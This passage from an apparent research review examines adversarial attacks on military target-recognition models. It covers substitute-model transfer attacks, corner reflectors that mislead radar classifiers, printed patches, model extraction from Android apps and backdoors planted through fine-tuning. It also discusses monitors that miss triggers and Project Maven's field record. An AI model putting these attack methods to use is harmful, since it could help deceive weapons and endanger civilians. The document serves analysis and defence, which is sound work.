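Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 0.2% of the time. The new method made up for most of the disadvantage of having no real images, at least for this standard attack. With stronger attacks, a ResNet-18 trained on real images caused errors almost 80% of the time, while the new method caused them about 58% of the time at best.

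The method adds random noise to the simulated images and uses the noisy copies in place of the missing real ones. It then fine-tunes the substitute network so that the most damaging alteration is nearly the same for each original image and its noisy copy. Finally, it adjusts some of the network's internal settings so that the network responds more smoothly to small changes.

One might expect a substitute that recognises real vehicles well to be better for preparing attacks on them. Peng and colleagues found that this was often wrong. These are averages over five runs with ResNet-18:

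| Change to the substitute | Accuracy on real images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 25.0% |
| Noise added during training | 90.9% | 17.6% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network during training | 81.1% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning stage of the new method | 77.4% | 36.2% |
| Both stages of the new method | 46.8% | 45.2% |

Attacks prepared on a substitute model were most effective when that model was the worst at recognising targets, and least effective when it was the best. An opponent whose own recognition software is poor could therefore still prepare effective attacks.

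The dataset helps the attacker, as it helped Inkawhich's models. SAMPLE's simulated vehicles closely match the real ones, and each alteration was calculated for the exact direction from which the real radar saw the vehicle. An opponent may have accurate 3D models of its own tanks, but it doesn't control where an aircraft will fly. The researchers also changed the image files directly. When they limited the attack to adding three bright spots, which is closer to what a physical object could do, the new method raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 35% on 100 test images.

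### Reflectors around a vehicle

An opponent can alter a radar image only by changing the echoes, and cannot change a single chosen pixel because the software combines many echoes into each part of the image. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, therefore altered the simulated radar signal before turning it into an image. Training on altered signals made the network only slightly harder to fool. The smallest change that could fool it grew from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's overall magnitude, while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. The targets were simple shapes such as cones and cylinders.

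A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, is a cheap way to change the echoes and appears to radar as a bright spot. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law et al., 2025) simulated four of them on and around each vehicle, facing different directions so that one would always be visible to the radar. A search program chose positions and angles to mislead a recognition model from as many directions as possible. The attack fooled the model 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for reflectors that covered the same directions but were otherwise placed at random. Eight reflectors raised the success rate to 82.2%. If the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, a single reflector worked 99.2% of the time.

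These figures are for an attacker with full access to the model. The simulation left out shadows and radar signals bouncing between the vehicle and the reflectors. In practice, the attacker would need to know the radar's specifications and place each reflector precisely, perhaps where it would block a hatch or a sensor. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar.

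RAND, an American research organisation, reached a more sceptical conclusion in its 2022 report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, and simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle. The detector's score fell from 57% to 32% on a measure that combines finding vehicles with identifying them correctly. Retraining it on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%.

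The RAND researchers also argue that bright spots would draw attention to a vehicle that the opponent wants to hide. But their retrained detector was tested with a reflector in the same central position each time. An opponent who moved the reflectors, as the search program in *SAIPAS* does, might cause new errors until the defender noticed and retrained the model again.

### Printed patterns seen from a drone

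The RAND team also tested printed patches outdoors. They attached the colourful patches to a Jeep, or laid them on the ground along its route, and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full access to three detectors, each trained on a different collection of aerial images. When they added the patches digitally to test images, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three.

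The printed patches worked much less well. At about 100 feet, they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. The researchers illustrate this with sample frames and give no success rate. The detectors were also not ideal for the test, because none had a class for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert conditions, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

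Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe. The required size depends on the camera, because a longer lens shows both the vehicle and the patch in more detail. This estimate for distant surveillance may not apply to a weapon that flies towards its target, because the patch would become clearer as the weapon approached.

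They also calculate that, at 30 frames per second, a patch that works on 99% of video frames would still fail about every 3.3 seconds, which would be enough to track the vehicle. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works on one frame will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could go unnoticed for much longer.

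### Altering pixels and altering a vehicle

Unlike a physical attack, a digital attack that changes pixels requires access to the network that carries images from the sensor to the model. An opponent with that access can often do something simpler and more harmful. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes ordinary cyber attacks on a system's AI as often more practical than mathematically designed ones, provided the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

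An opponent who alters the vehicle needs no access to the network but cannot directly control the image. Not knowing the model is a smaller obstacle than lacking that control. In a RAND test on small everyday photographs, a digital attack cut a simple model's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Secrecy gave this model much less protection than the drone's detectors got from the difficulty of making an alteration that still works when seen through the sensor.

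Using several sensors makes an attack harder still. A printed patch doesn't affect a radar image, and a corner reflector doesn't hide a tank from a camera, so an opponent would have to fool both sensors at once. But the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote, because several sensors can fail together, as they did before a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They recommend that the system keep a record of each object over time and match new detections to it, even when the sensors classify it differently.

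Overall, they conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because cheaper methods often work better. In a test of software that identifies speakers in intercepted audio, slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate cut accuracy from 82% to 32%, while a sophisticated adversarial attack cut it only to 70%.

The study didn't cover decoys or other attacks that make a system report a target that isn't there. It also assumed a surveillance system in which people check every detection before anyone acts on it. Its conclusion therefore doesn't extend to an attack that makes an autonomous weapon mistake a bus for a tank.

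## Evidence from systems in use

The RAND researchers based their reassuring conclusion on the assumption that people check every detection before anyone acts on it. Evidence from systems in use is relevant to that assumption and to how well recognition software works outside a laboratory, but armed forces publish little of this evidence. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Project Maven, the best-known US military AI programme, has a classified budget and has been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests for years. Civilian products are easier to study, because researchers can download them and regulators can make companies report crashes.

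| Case | Disclosure | What is public | Is it known how developers built the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Android apps | High | Method, success rates and reasons for failure | Yes |
| Self-driving car crashes | Medium | Crash reports that companies must file | No |
| Project Maven | Low | Accuracy figures without the tests behind them, and interviews | No |
| US Air Force target recogniser | Low | Two rough percentages and a short description | No |
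| Strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Very low | Officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry | No |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | Very low | An unnamed source's description | No |

Too little is public about any of the military cases to show whether transfer learning caused a failure. An outsider would need to know which pre-trained model the developers used and which layers they retrained, and would need to compare the system with a second model trained from random weights on the same military images. If both models failed in snow, the likely cause would be a lack of snow in those images, not the use of a pre-trained model.

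### The US Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the new data, yet it was 90% confident in its answers.

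The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from the result which change caused the failure. Testers could have found out by changing one at a time, for example by showing the program a single missile from overhead. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible whichever change was responsible. The change of angle was large by research standards, since the angle changes by only two degrees in the standard test on MSTAR, the radar dataset.

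The program was poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate. If it gave 100 answers with 90% confidence, an operator would expect about 10 mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75. With corrected confidence figures, the operator would have reason to look for other evidence, but the program would not recognise any more missiles.

Simpson's two figures don't show whether the confidence scores were useful. If the program was 90% confident in every answer, no cut-off would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But if it was 99% confident on average when right and 87% when wrong, its average confidence would still be 90% (0.25 × 99 + 0.75 × 87), and an operator could discard most of the mistakes by ignoring answers below about 95%.

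Nobody was trying to fool the program, so the result is evidence of brittleness, not of a successful attack. An opponent who learned of it might still exploit the weakness. If the number of missiles caused the failure, parking several launchers close together could be enough to fool the program.

### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using computer vision. Its algorithms now feed into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets.

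The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Project Maven come from Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg. York (2024) repeats them in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

These figures don't include false alarms, and the comparison with soldiers doesn't account for speed. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that software can search areas far too large for people to cover, and that people then check what it finds.

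If an area contained 1,000 tanks and analysts had time to look at a fifth of the images, they would find about 168 tanks at 84% accuracy. Software that searched every image would find 600 at 60% accuracy and 300 at 30%, so it could find more tanks than the analysts even in snow. But if it also flagged 10,000 empty patches of ground, the analysts might not have time to check its results.

Two earlier figures for Maven differ, but both could be true if they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithms were about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. If software finds 80 of 100 real vehicles and also flags 100 bushes and rocks, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

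The first users of Project Maven's software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that the software examined each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off and distracted them. They began to use it only after a specialist worked alongside them and adjusted how it displayed objects. It later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

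### Moving from desert to jungle and snow

Manson told The Wire China that Maven's models had become good enough in deserts but fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, by the same account, the models couldn't recognise tanks or find objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage.

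Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The US then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. Scores began to recover, but Manson says this took time. She doesn't give the new scores or say whether the companies fine-tuned their existing models or trained new ones.

The low scores therefore describe models that nobody had yet adapted to Ukraine. Transfer learning is meant to solve this problem, and the recovery suggests that new local images helped. That fits the benchmark finding that more varied training data is the most dependable remedy for natural changes. But Ukraine differed from the earlier deployments in its weather, terrain and vehicles, and perhaps in the mix of drone and satellite images, so the fall can't be attributed to snow alone.

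How long retraining takes matters a great deal in war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its suppliers built the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. A 90-day cycle can keep up with the seasons, but an opponent could change its camouflage several times in that period. Soldiers can also miss a decline unless they have another way to find out what the algorithm missed.

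More training data has not solved every problem. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. The resulting algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the top US general, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want. On a small uncrewed boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking, and a second camera might help more with that than additional training images.

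### Wider use and fewer human checks

Maven has spread quickly since Bloomberg reported the 60% figure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the 18th Airborne Corps' first test in August 2020 "did not go especially well". Two years later, 20 people using the system could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences, and in September the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

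None of these figures measures how well the platform recognizes targets. The platform also merges maps, messages and intelligence reports and passes requests up the chain of command, so it can save a lot of work even if its tank detector is mediocre. The same caution applies to the October 2021 exercise covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. An Army colonel reported that decisions that might have taken five hours took one, and that accuracy improved. These results describe people working with software, and their combined performance can improve while the software's error rate stays the same.

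Large language models have since increased the pace. According to Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the models were added and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson warns that the ability to verify targets is eroding, although many people can share the checking. According to her interview with Hendrix, US Central Command said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in its campaign against Iran by April 2026. She had separately established that the command was using Maven.

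Manson also told Hendrix that people used to take part at six points in each decision in the targeting process she studied in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of these points, and at a fourth the person only supervised. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

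This weakens RAND's assumption but doesn't refute it. A person who approves detections that quickly is unlikely to catch many errors, especially if the software attaches high confidence to its mistakes, as the Air Force's program did.

### Old records and human decisions

Some of the worst reported mistakes have little to do with image recognition. On 28 February 2026 an air strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The news site 凤凰网 relays US media accounts of what Pentagon investigators found in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Intelligence records had listed the site as a military facility for years, and still did. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

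EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also cites a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

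If these accounts are right, old data and excessive trust in the system explain the strike better than a failure to recognise an image. A better tank detector would have made no difference. A tool that compared recent pictures with old records might have helped, but staff seem to have relied on a check that nobody had confirmed existed. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, so these explanations remain provisional.

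Shabibi (2026) describes a different kind of mistake in *Maven's dawn*. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven correctly identified a vehicle, but an object detector can't determine whether the people inside pose a threat.

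Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

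People also make such mistakes without this kind of AI. Manson told Hendrix about a targeting device that ran out of power in Afghanistan in 2001. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the American troops who had called for it. Kraus mentions the US drone strike, carried out without Maven, that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. A fair assessment of a recognition system would compare its mistakes with those of the process it replaces, but armed forces have published very little that would allow this comparison.

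### Jamming and disguise in Ukraine

A miss caused by jamming can also look like a failure of recognition. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link may miss even if its operator has correctly identified the target. Because of jamming, many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, and armed forces want drones that can finish an attack without a link.

A higher hit rate with such guidance doesn't show how well the drone recognises targets. Suppose 100 piloted drones attack, and jamming causes 60 of them to miss. If onboard guidance lets 40 of those 60 hit, hits double from 40 to 80. That could happen even if the software is worse than a pilot at telling a tank from a truck. Analysts would need to break down the increase by cause before crediting the recognition model.

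Some of this guidance works out a drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored data, without recognising objects. York cites an unnamed source who told CNN in April 2024 that Ukrainian long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data, which kept them accurate under jamming. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that early Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar method before satellite navigation. Attacks on Russian refineries had disrupted 12% to 14% of the country's refining capacity by April 2024, but that figure doesn't separate drones with this technology from the rest.

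If a weapon finds its target by matching stored images, an opponent can try to fool it by changing how the target looks. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft from above. Moore was giving an illustration, not reporting a test result, so her remark doesn't show how often the tyres fool a real weapon.

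Using the tyres requires no access to the model and no calculation. They are much cruder than the optimised patches and reflectors in the experiments on aerial and radar images, but they are large and easy to put in place. As with reflectors, retraining would help only until the opponent changed the disguise.

Destroyed vehicles can have a similar effect without any plan to deceive. Maven had difficulty early on with tanks that had lost their turrets, so it could have counted a wreck as a working tank. An opponent who noticed this could deliberately leave wrecks in place to attract fire.

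### Attacks on real Android apps

Civilian software provides much better evidence about attacks on models built by transfer learning. Wang and colleagues had shown that such attacks work, but only on models they built themselves. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, tested apps that people could download.

Researchers collected 63,112 Android apps from Google Play and found 394 with models in a common format for phones. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard tools for faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained models that developers had fine-tuned from public ones.

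A phone app contains its model, so the researchers began the attack by extracting the model and comparing it with public ones. They took a public model as the likely original if its structure matched by at least 80%, then compared the weights to see which layers the developer had left unchanged. This is easier than in the test by Wang and colleagues, who had to infer the original from the model's answers.

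An attacker can't compute adversarial examples directly from a model in the phone format, so in the second step the researchers built a substitute by fine-tuning the same public model in the same way. The substitute had to distinguish only two classes, the one they wanted the app to get wrong and one other. In the third step, they made adversarial examples on the substitute and showed them to the app.

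The researchers fooled 38 of the 53 apps (71.7%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. The other attacks failed for two main reasons. Some apps lacked a file listing the classes, so the researchers couldn't choose a class to target. For rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, they couldn't find enough pictures to train a good substitute model. These attacks failed because the attackers lacked information, so they don't show that the models can resist attack.

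The 71.7% is a share of apps, not of pictures. Laboratory tests on models with frozen features give a better idea of how often each altered picture works:

| Task | Attack using only the public model | Attack using a substitute | Substitute trained on the most easily confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |

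Each figure comes from only 50 pictures of one class, so small differences mean little. The attack worked best on traffic signs, and Huang and Chen attribute this to how similar the signs are to one another. If they are right, the attack may also work well on types of tank, which are similar to one another too.

Retraining more layers didn't protect the flower model. The substitute attack succeeded 36% of the time when all the copied layers were frozen, and 50% to 58% of the time when the developer had retrained 10 to 60 of the 154 copied layers. Wang and colleagues found that retraining helped, but their attacker used the public model unchanged. The flower model's attacker could see which layers had changed and retrain the same ones.

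An opponent can't download a weapon's software from an app store, but may recover it from the battlefield. Manson told The Wire China that the CIA had supplied Ukraine with simple uncrewed jet skis, one of which later washed up in Turkey. Anyone who finds such a craft may be able to extract its model, unless the developer encrypted it well. The rest of the attack would be harder than with an app, because the opponent would have to alter a vehicle instead of a picture.

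### What self-driving cars suggest about weapons

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they use neural networks in a setting where mistakes can kill, and US companies have to report their crashes. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (Cummings, 2026) draws on these reports. It classes 50% of the 2023 crashes in California as possible false detections, 33% as unexpected actions by other people, 10% as missed detections and 7% as planning mistakes.

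In the largest group, a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it. A weapon making the same error would detect a target that doesn't exist, a risk the RAND study left out. Cummings writes that nobody knows what causes these false detections, although there is some evidence that shadows do. Low sun, another ordinary change in conditions, may also contribute.

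Cummings compares the 50% figure with human drivers, for whom about 30% of crashes are of this kind, but a share can rise because other crashes become rarer. If human drivers have 30 such crashes and 70 others over some distance, self-driving cars with 30 such crashes and 30 others over the same distance would reach 50% without any extra false braking. The word "possible" in the category's name also matters, because some cars may have braked for something real.

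A 2023 accident in San Francisco shows that detecting a person correctly isn't enough to keep them safe. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her. It then failed to register that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Its sensors had recorded the collision, but the software did not connect it with the person it had just detected. RAND's advice to keep a record of each object over time addresses a similar weakness.

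Nobody was trying to deceive these cars, so the crashes are evidence only about accidental changes in conditions. Cummings says that most AI in weapons still follows fixed rules, so the lessons are most relevant to the systems that armed forces are now trying to introduce. Her case against generative AI in weapons is weaker, because it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, and her statement that such models can't reliably do mathematics is out of date.

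Cummings's argument for physical testing is stronger. Developers had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The two categories that caused the other 83% emerged only when self-driving cars drove on public roads. The companies that run these cars also rely on remote staff to help when a car gets stuck, but a weapon may move too fast for anyone to step in. She therefore recommends that countries build physical test ranges for military AI and share the cost with companies, instead of relying on simulation alone.

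## Legal and policy analysis of weapon systems

Tests measure how often a weapon errs, but armed forces also have legal duties about whom it may hit. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires people who plan and carry out attacks to do what they reasonably can to spare civilians, though it does not require weapons to be free of error. Whether they have met this duty therefore depends largely on which errors were foreseeable. Errors caused by a snowstorm are easy to foresee, but those caused by a hidden pattern on a bus, meant to deceive the weapon, may not be.

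### Duties in attack

The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the US has signed but not ratified. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objects. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking that a target is military and choosing methods that put fewer civilians at risk.

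A recognition model's errors can undermine an attacker's duties under the law of war. If the model labels a bus as a tank, the weapon may attack civilians. If it finds the tank but misses the people beside it, whoever weighs the likely harm will underestimate it. One precaution is to use a weapon only in places like those where it passed its tests.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapon review.

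### Weapon reviews after retraining

A review covers the weapon the reviewers examined and the uses they expected. For an artillery shell, the result can remain valid for years because later shells behave much like the first. A recognition model can change in an afternoon, since fine-tuning can make it perform worse in unfamiliar conditions, remove its resistance to attack or, as in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, activate a dormant backdoor. A favourable review of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. The battlefield can also change while the model stays the same, as when Project Maven's detectors were used in snow.

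Article 36 sets no threshold for when changed software becomes a new weapon. A full legal review of every update would be slow, but without any review, the original approval would rest on outdated tests. One workable rule would be to repeat the tests whenever the weights change, and the legal review whenever a change affects the reasons for approval. Such changes include a new type of target, a move from open sea to a city, or the removal of a human check.

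Even repeating the tests can be difficult. Suppose reviewers approve a weapon on condition that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets. To establish this with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that many trials by luck about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If developers then fine-tuned the model for a new region, testers would need another 3,000 trials there. A unit with only 300 suitable test pictures could show at best that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. The lack of data that makes transfer learning attractive also makes it hard to prove that the adapted model is safe. These figures apply only to vehicles like those in the trials, not to ones that an opponent has deliberately altered.

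Tampering is even harder for reviewers to detect. Kwik (2024) points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that a state could review a poisoned weapon in good faith and approve it. Kwik lists transfer learning, unverified public datasets and outsourced labelling among the shortcuts that expose developers to outside influence. A state that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is more likely to have broken its duties than one that took all reasonable steps and still missed a sophisticated backdoor. It is less clear which steps count as reasonable. The two general scanners that Jin and colleagues tried missed nearly all of the tampered models.

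According to Kwik, commanders are entitled to trust a favourable review but must watch for signs that a weapon is compromised or that opponents are trying to fool it. Kwik cites William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, who argues that attackers must do everything feasible to protect their systems against known interference that would make those systems indiscriminate. On this view, an army that learns that a disguise makes its detector confuse buses with tanks can no longer rely on an earlier review.

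### Testing advice for the US Air Force

The most detailed advice on testing comes from *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a National Academies expert committee for the US Air Force. According to Federal News Network, the service built its testing system for physical weapons. Traditionally, developers test a weapon first, then operational testers try it in realistic conditions before units receive it. The committee found no clear line between these stages for AI, because the data and software keep changing. It recommended testing throughout a system's life and fitting systems in use with instruments that record their performance.

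Such records matter because conditions often change gradually. The National Academies cite dirt building up on a sensor, a changing landscape and an update to the sensor's software as examples. Each can slowly reduce accuracy without any obvious failure. Realistic trials and tests on images not used in training can reveal many such problems, and retraining may then fix them.

Backdoors need a different approach, because testers can't try every possible trigger. The committee recommends restricting access to models and data, and adding a monitor to detect abnormal performance during use. Testers can plant a backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the resulting failure. But a monitor designed to detect a general decline could easily miss a trigger that an opponent uses once, at a decisive moment.

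Retraining a model on pictures from the battlefield helps it adapt but also creates a risk, because an opponent can influence what the pictures show. For instance, an opponent could put out decoys that labellers mistake for real vehicles, so that the next version of the model learns the wrong appearance. Keeping training data separate from operational networks makes tampering harder but slows updates, which the committee calls an inherent trade-off.

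It also recommends independent red teams, which act as an opponent and look for weaknesses. Testers can turn each weakness a red team finds into a standard test for later versions.

The right settings for a detector also depend on the mission. For targeting, a military may want few false alarms even if the detector misses more vehicles. For surveillance, it may prefer to find as many vehicles as possible and let analysts discard the false alarms. Approval for surveillance is therefore a poor basis for using the same detector in a missile.

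The attack by Wang and colleagues needs only the public pre-trained model, and the National Academies themselves note that attacks prepared on an accessible model can work on another. Their committee's finding is therefore too sweeping when it describes existing research as assuming unimpeded access to the model and calls such attacks unlikely to be practical against protected Air Force systems. RAND's outdoor tests, in which printed patches mostly failed, are a better reason to doubt that laboratory attacks will work in the field.

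The committee sets no fixed amount of testing as sufficient. The amount needed depends on factors such as urgency, the risks and how predictable the system must be. The National Academies say caution about new technology with unknown effects should guide the Air Force but not leave it "unduly constrained".

*Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines data. According to Kwik's summary of the study, training data should ideally be complete, relevant, accurate and faithful to the conditions in which the system will operate. Those who deploy a system should take all feasible measures to prevent failures, including harm caused by an opponent interfering with its data. Transfer learning can partly make up for a small dataset, but it can't make pictures taken in summer faithful to winter conditions.

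### Adversarial attacks and human control

Tests can reduce the number of errors a weapon makes, but some will remain, so many lawyers want a person to be able to stop it. Diplomats often call this "meaningful human control". Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that adversarial attacks make such control more necessary and harder to achieve.

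Adversarial attacks make human oversight more necessary because they cause errors that people would not make. In one experiment, small changes to a picture of a school bus made a network label it an ostrich, though any person would still see a bus. In another, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. A person looking at the same scene can act as a fail-safe.

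Human control is hard to achieve because the operator needs to understand what the system is doing. Amoroso and colleagues say operators should know what information the system is using and why it recommends a particular action. But an opponent can attack the explanation too. In one study, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck, and the system still labelled it a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who saw that explanation might reject a correct answer, and a similar attack might make a wrong answer look well founded.

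Restricting AI to giving advice leaves the problem in place, because an opponent can also attack a system that recommends targets to a person. How much the human check helps then depends on whether the operator sees the scene independently of the software. An operator with a clear picture of a bus and a minute to study it will probably notice that the software has mislabeled it as a tank. That isn't possible for an operator who sees only a map symbol marked "tank", or for one who approves a target every few seconds. An officer described approving targets at that rate with Maven.

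Amoroso and colleagues also write that no patch can prevent these attacks, because the weaknesses are inherent in today's deep learning. The experiments on defences support a more limited claim, since adversarial training made some attacks much less successful, though with a trade-off.

Checking that a state keeps people in control of its weapons would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside who selects the targets, and the state could change the software after they leave. Amoroso and colleagues support a "glass box" proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts. Each weapon would securely record how its operators took part in every engagement, and a treaty organisation could request the record if it had evidence of a violation.

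### Who is responsible when a countermeasure redirects a weapon

Suppose an army hands out bags at a market, and a pattern printed on the bags makes an opponent's automatic gun classify them as rifles and shoot the shoppers. The gun's owner fired the shots, but the people who made the bags caused the error. Kwik asks which side has the duties of an attacker, and worries that each could blame the other while civilians go unprotected.

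Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. If a bomb misses because the enemy used deception, the side that dropped it is still the attacker and must still consider civilians. A hacker who takes full control of a weapon, however, becomes responsible for what it does. A misleading pattern falls between these two cases because it influences the weapon without taking it over.

The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence, and a printed bag isn't violent. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with cyber attacks, and many now look at an act's effects instead. Judging by effects alone would make people responsible for results they couldn't have predicted, so Kwik proposes that a countermeasure counts as an attack if its author intends violence or could reasonably foresee it.

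| Effect of the countermeasure | Example | Is its author an attacker, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | It classifies its owner's tanks as enemy tanks | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians, as intended | It classifies shoppers' bags as rifles | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| The weapon fires at something else, no matter what | It detects tanks that aren't there | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
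| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Poisoned training data causes random errors | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon overlooks a real target | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers | Normally no |

The answer in the third case can depend on the setting. False tanks in an empty field may only waste ammunition, but in a town some of the shots will probably hit civilians. If whoever creates the false tanks counts as an attacker, they must weigh that harm and try to reduce it, for example by waiting until the street is empty. Otherwise, they must still take care to spare civilians, but the proportionality rule doesn't apply to them.

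Someone who poisons training data months in advance can rarely predict where the weapon will be when it fails, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is the most likely to count as one, because the person who planted it chooses when and where to use the trigger.

Kwik's position goes further than the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, an expert statement of the law that does not bind states. Under the manual, responsibility shifts to a person who interferes with a weapon in order to choose its targets or make it strike indiscriminately. If that person merely foresees indiscriminate strikes, the weapon's owner keeps the attacker's legal duties. Kwik would shift those duties to the person interfering in this case too, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the adversarial pattern before the weapon fires. The owner must still monitor the weapon and guard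 against foreseeable countermeasures, whatever the opponent has done.

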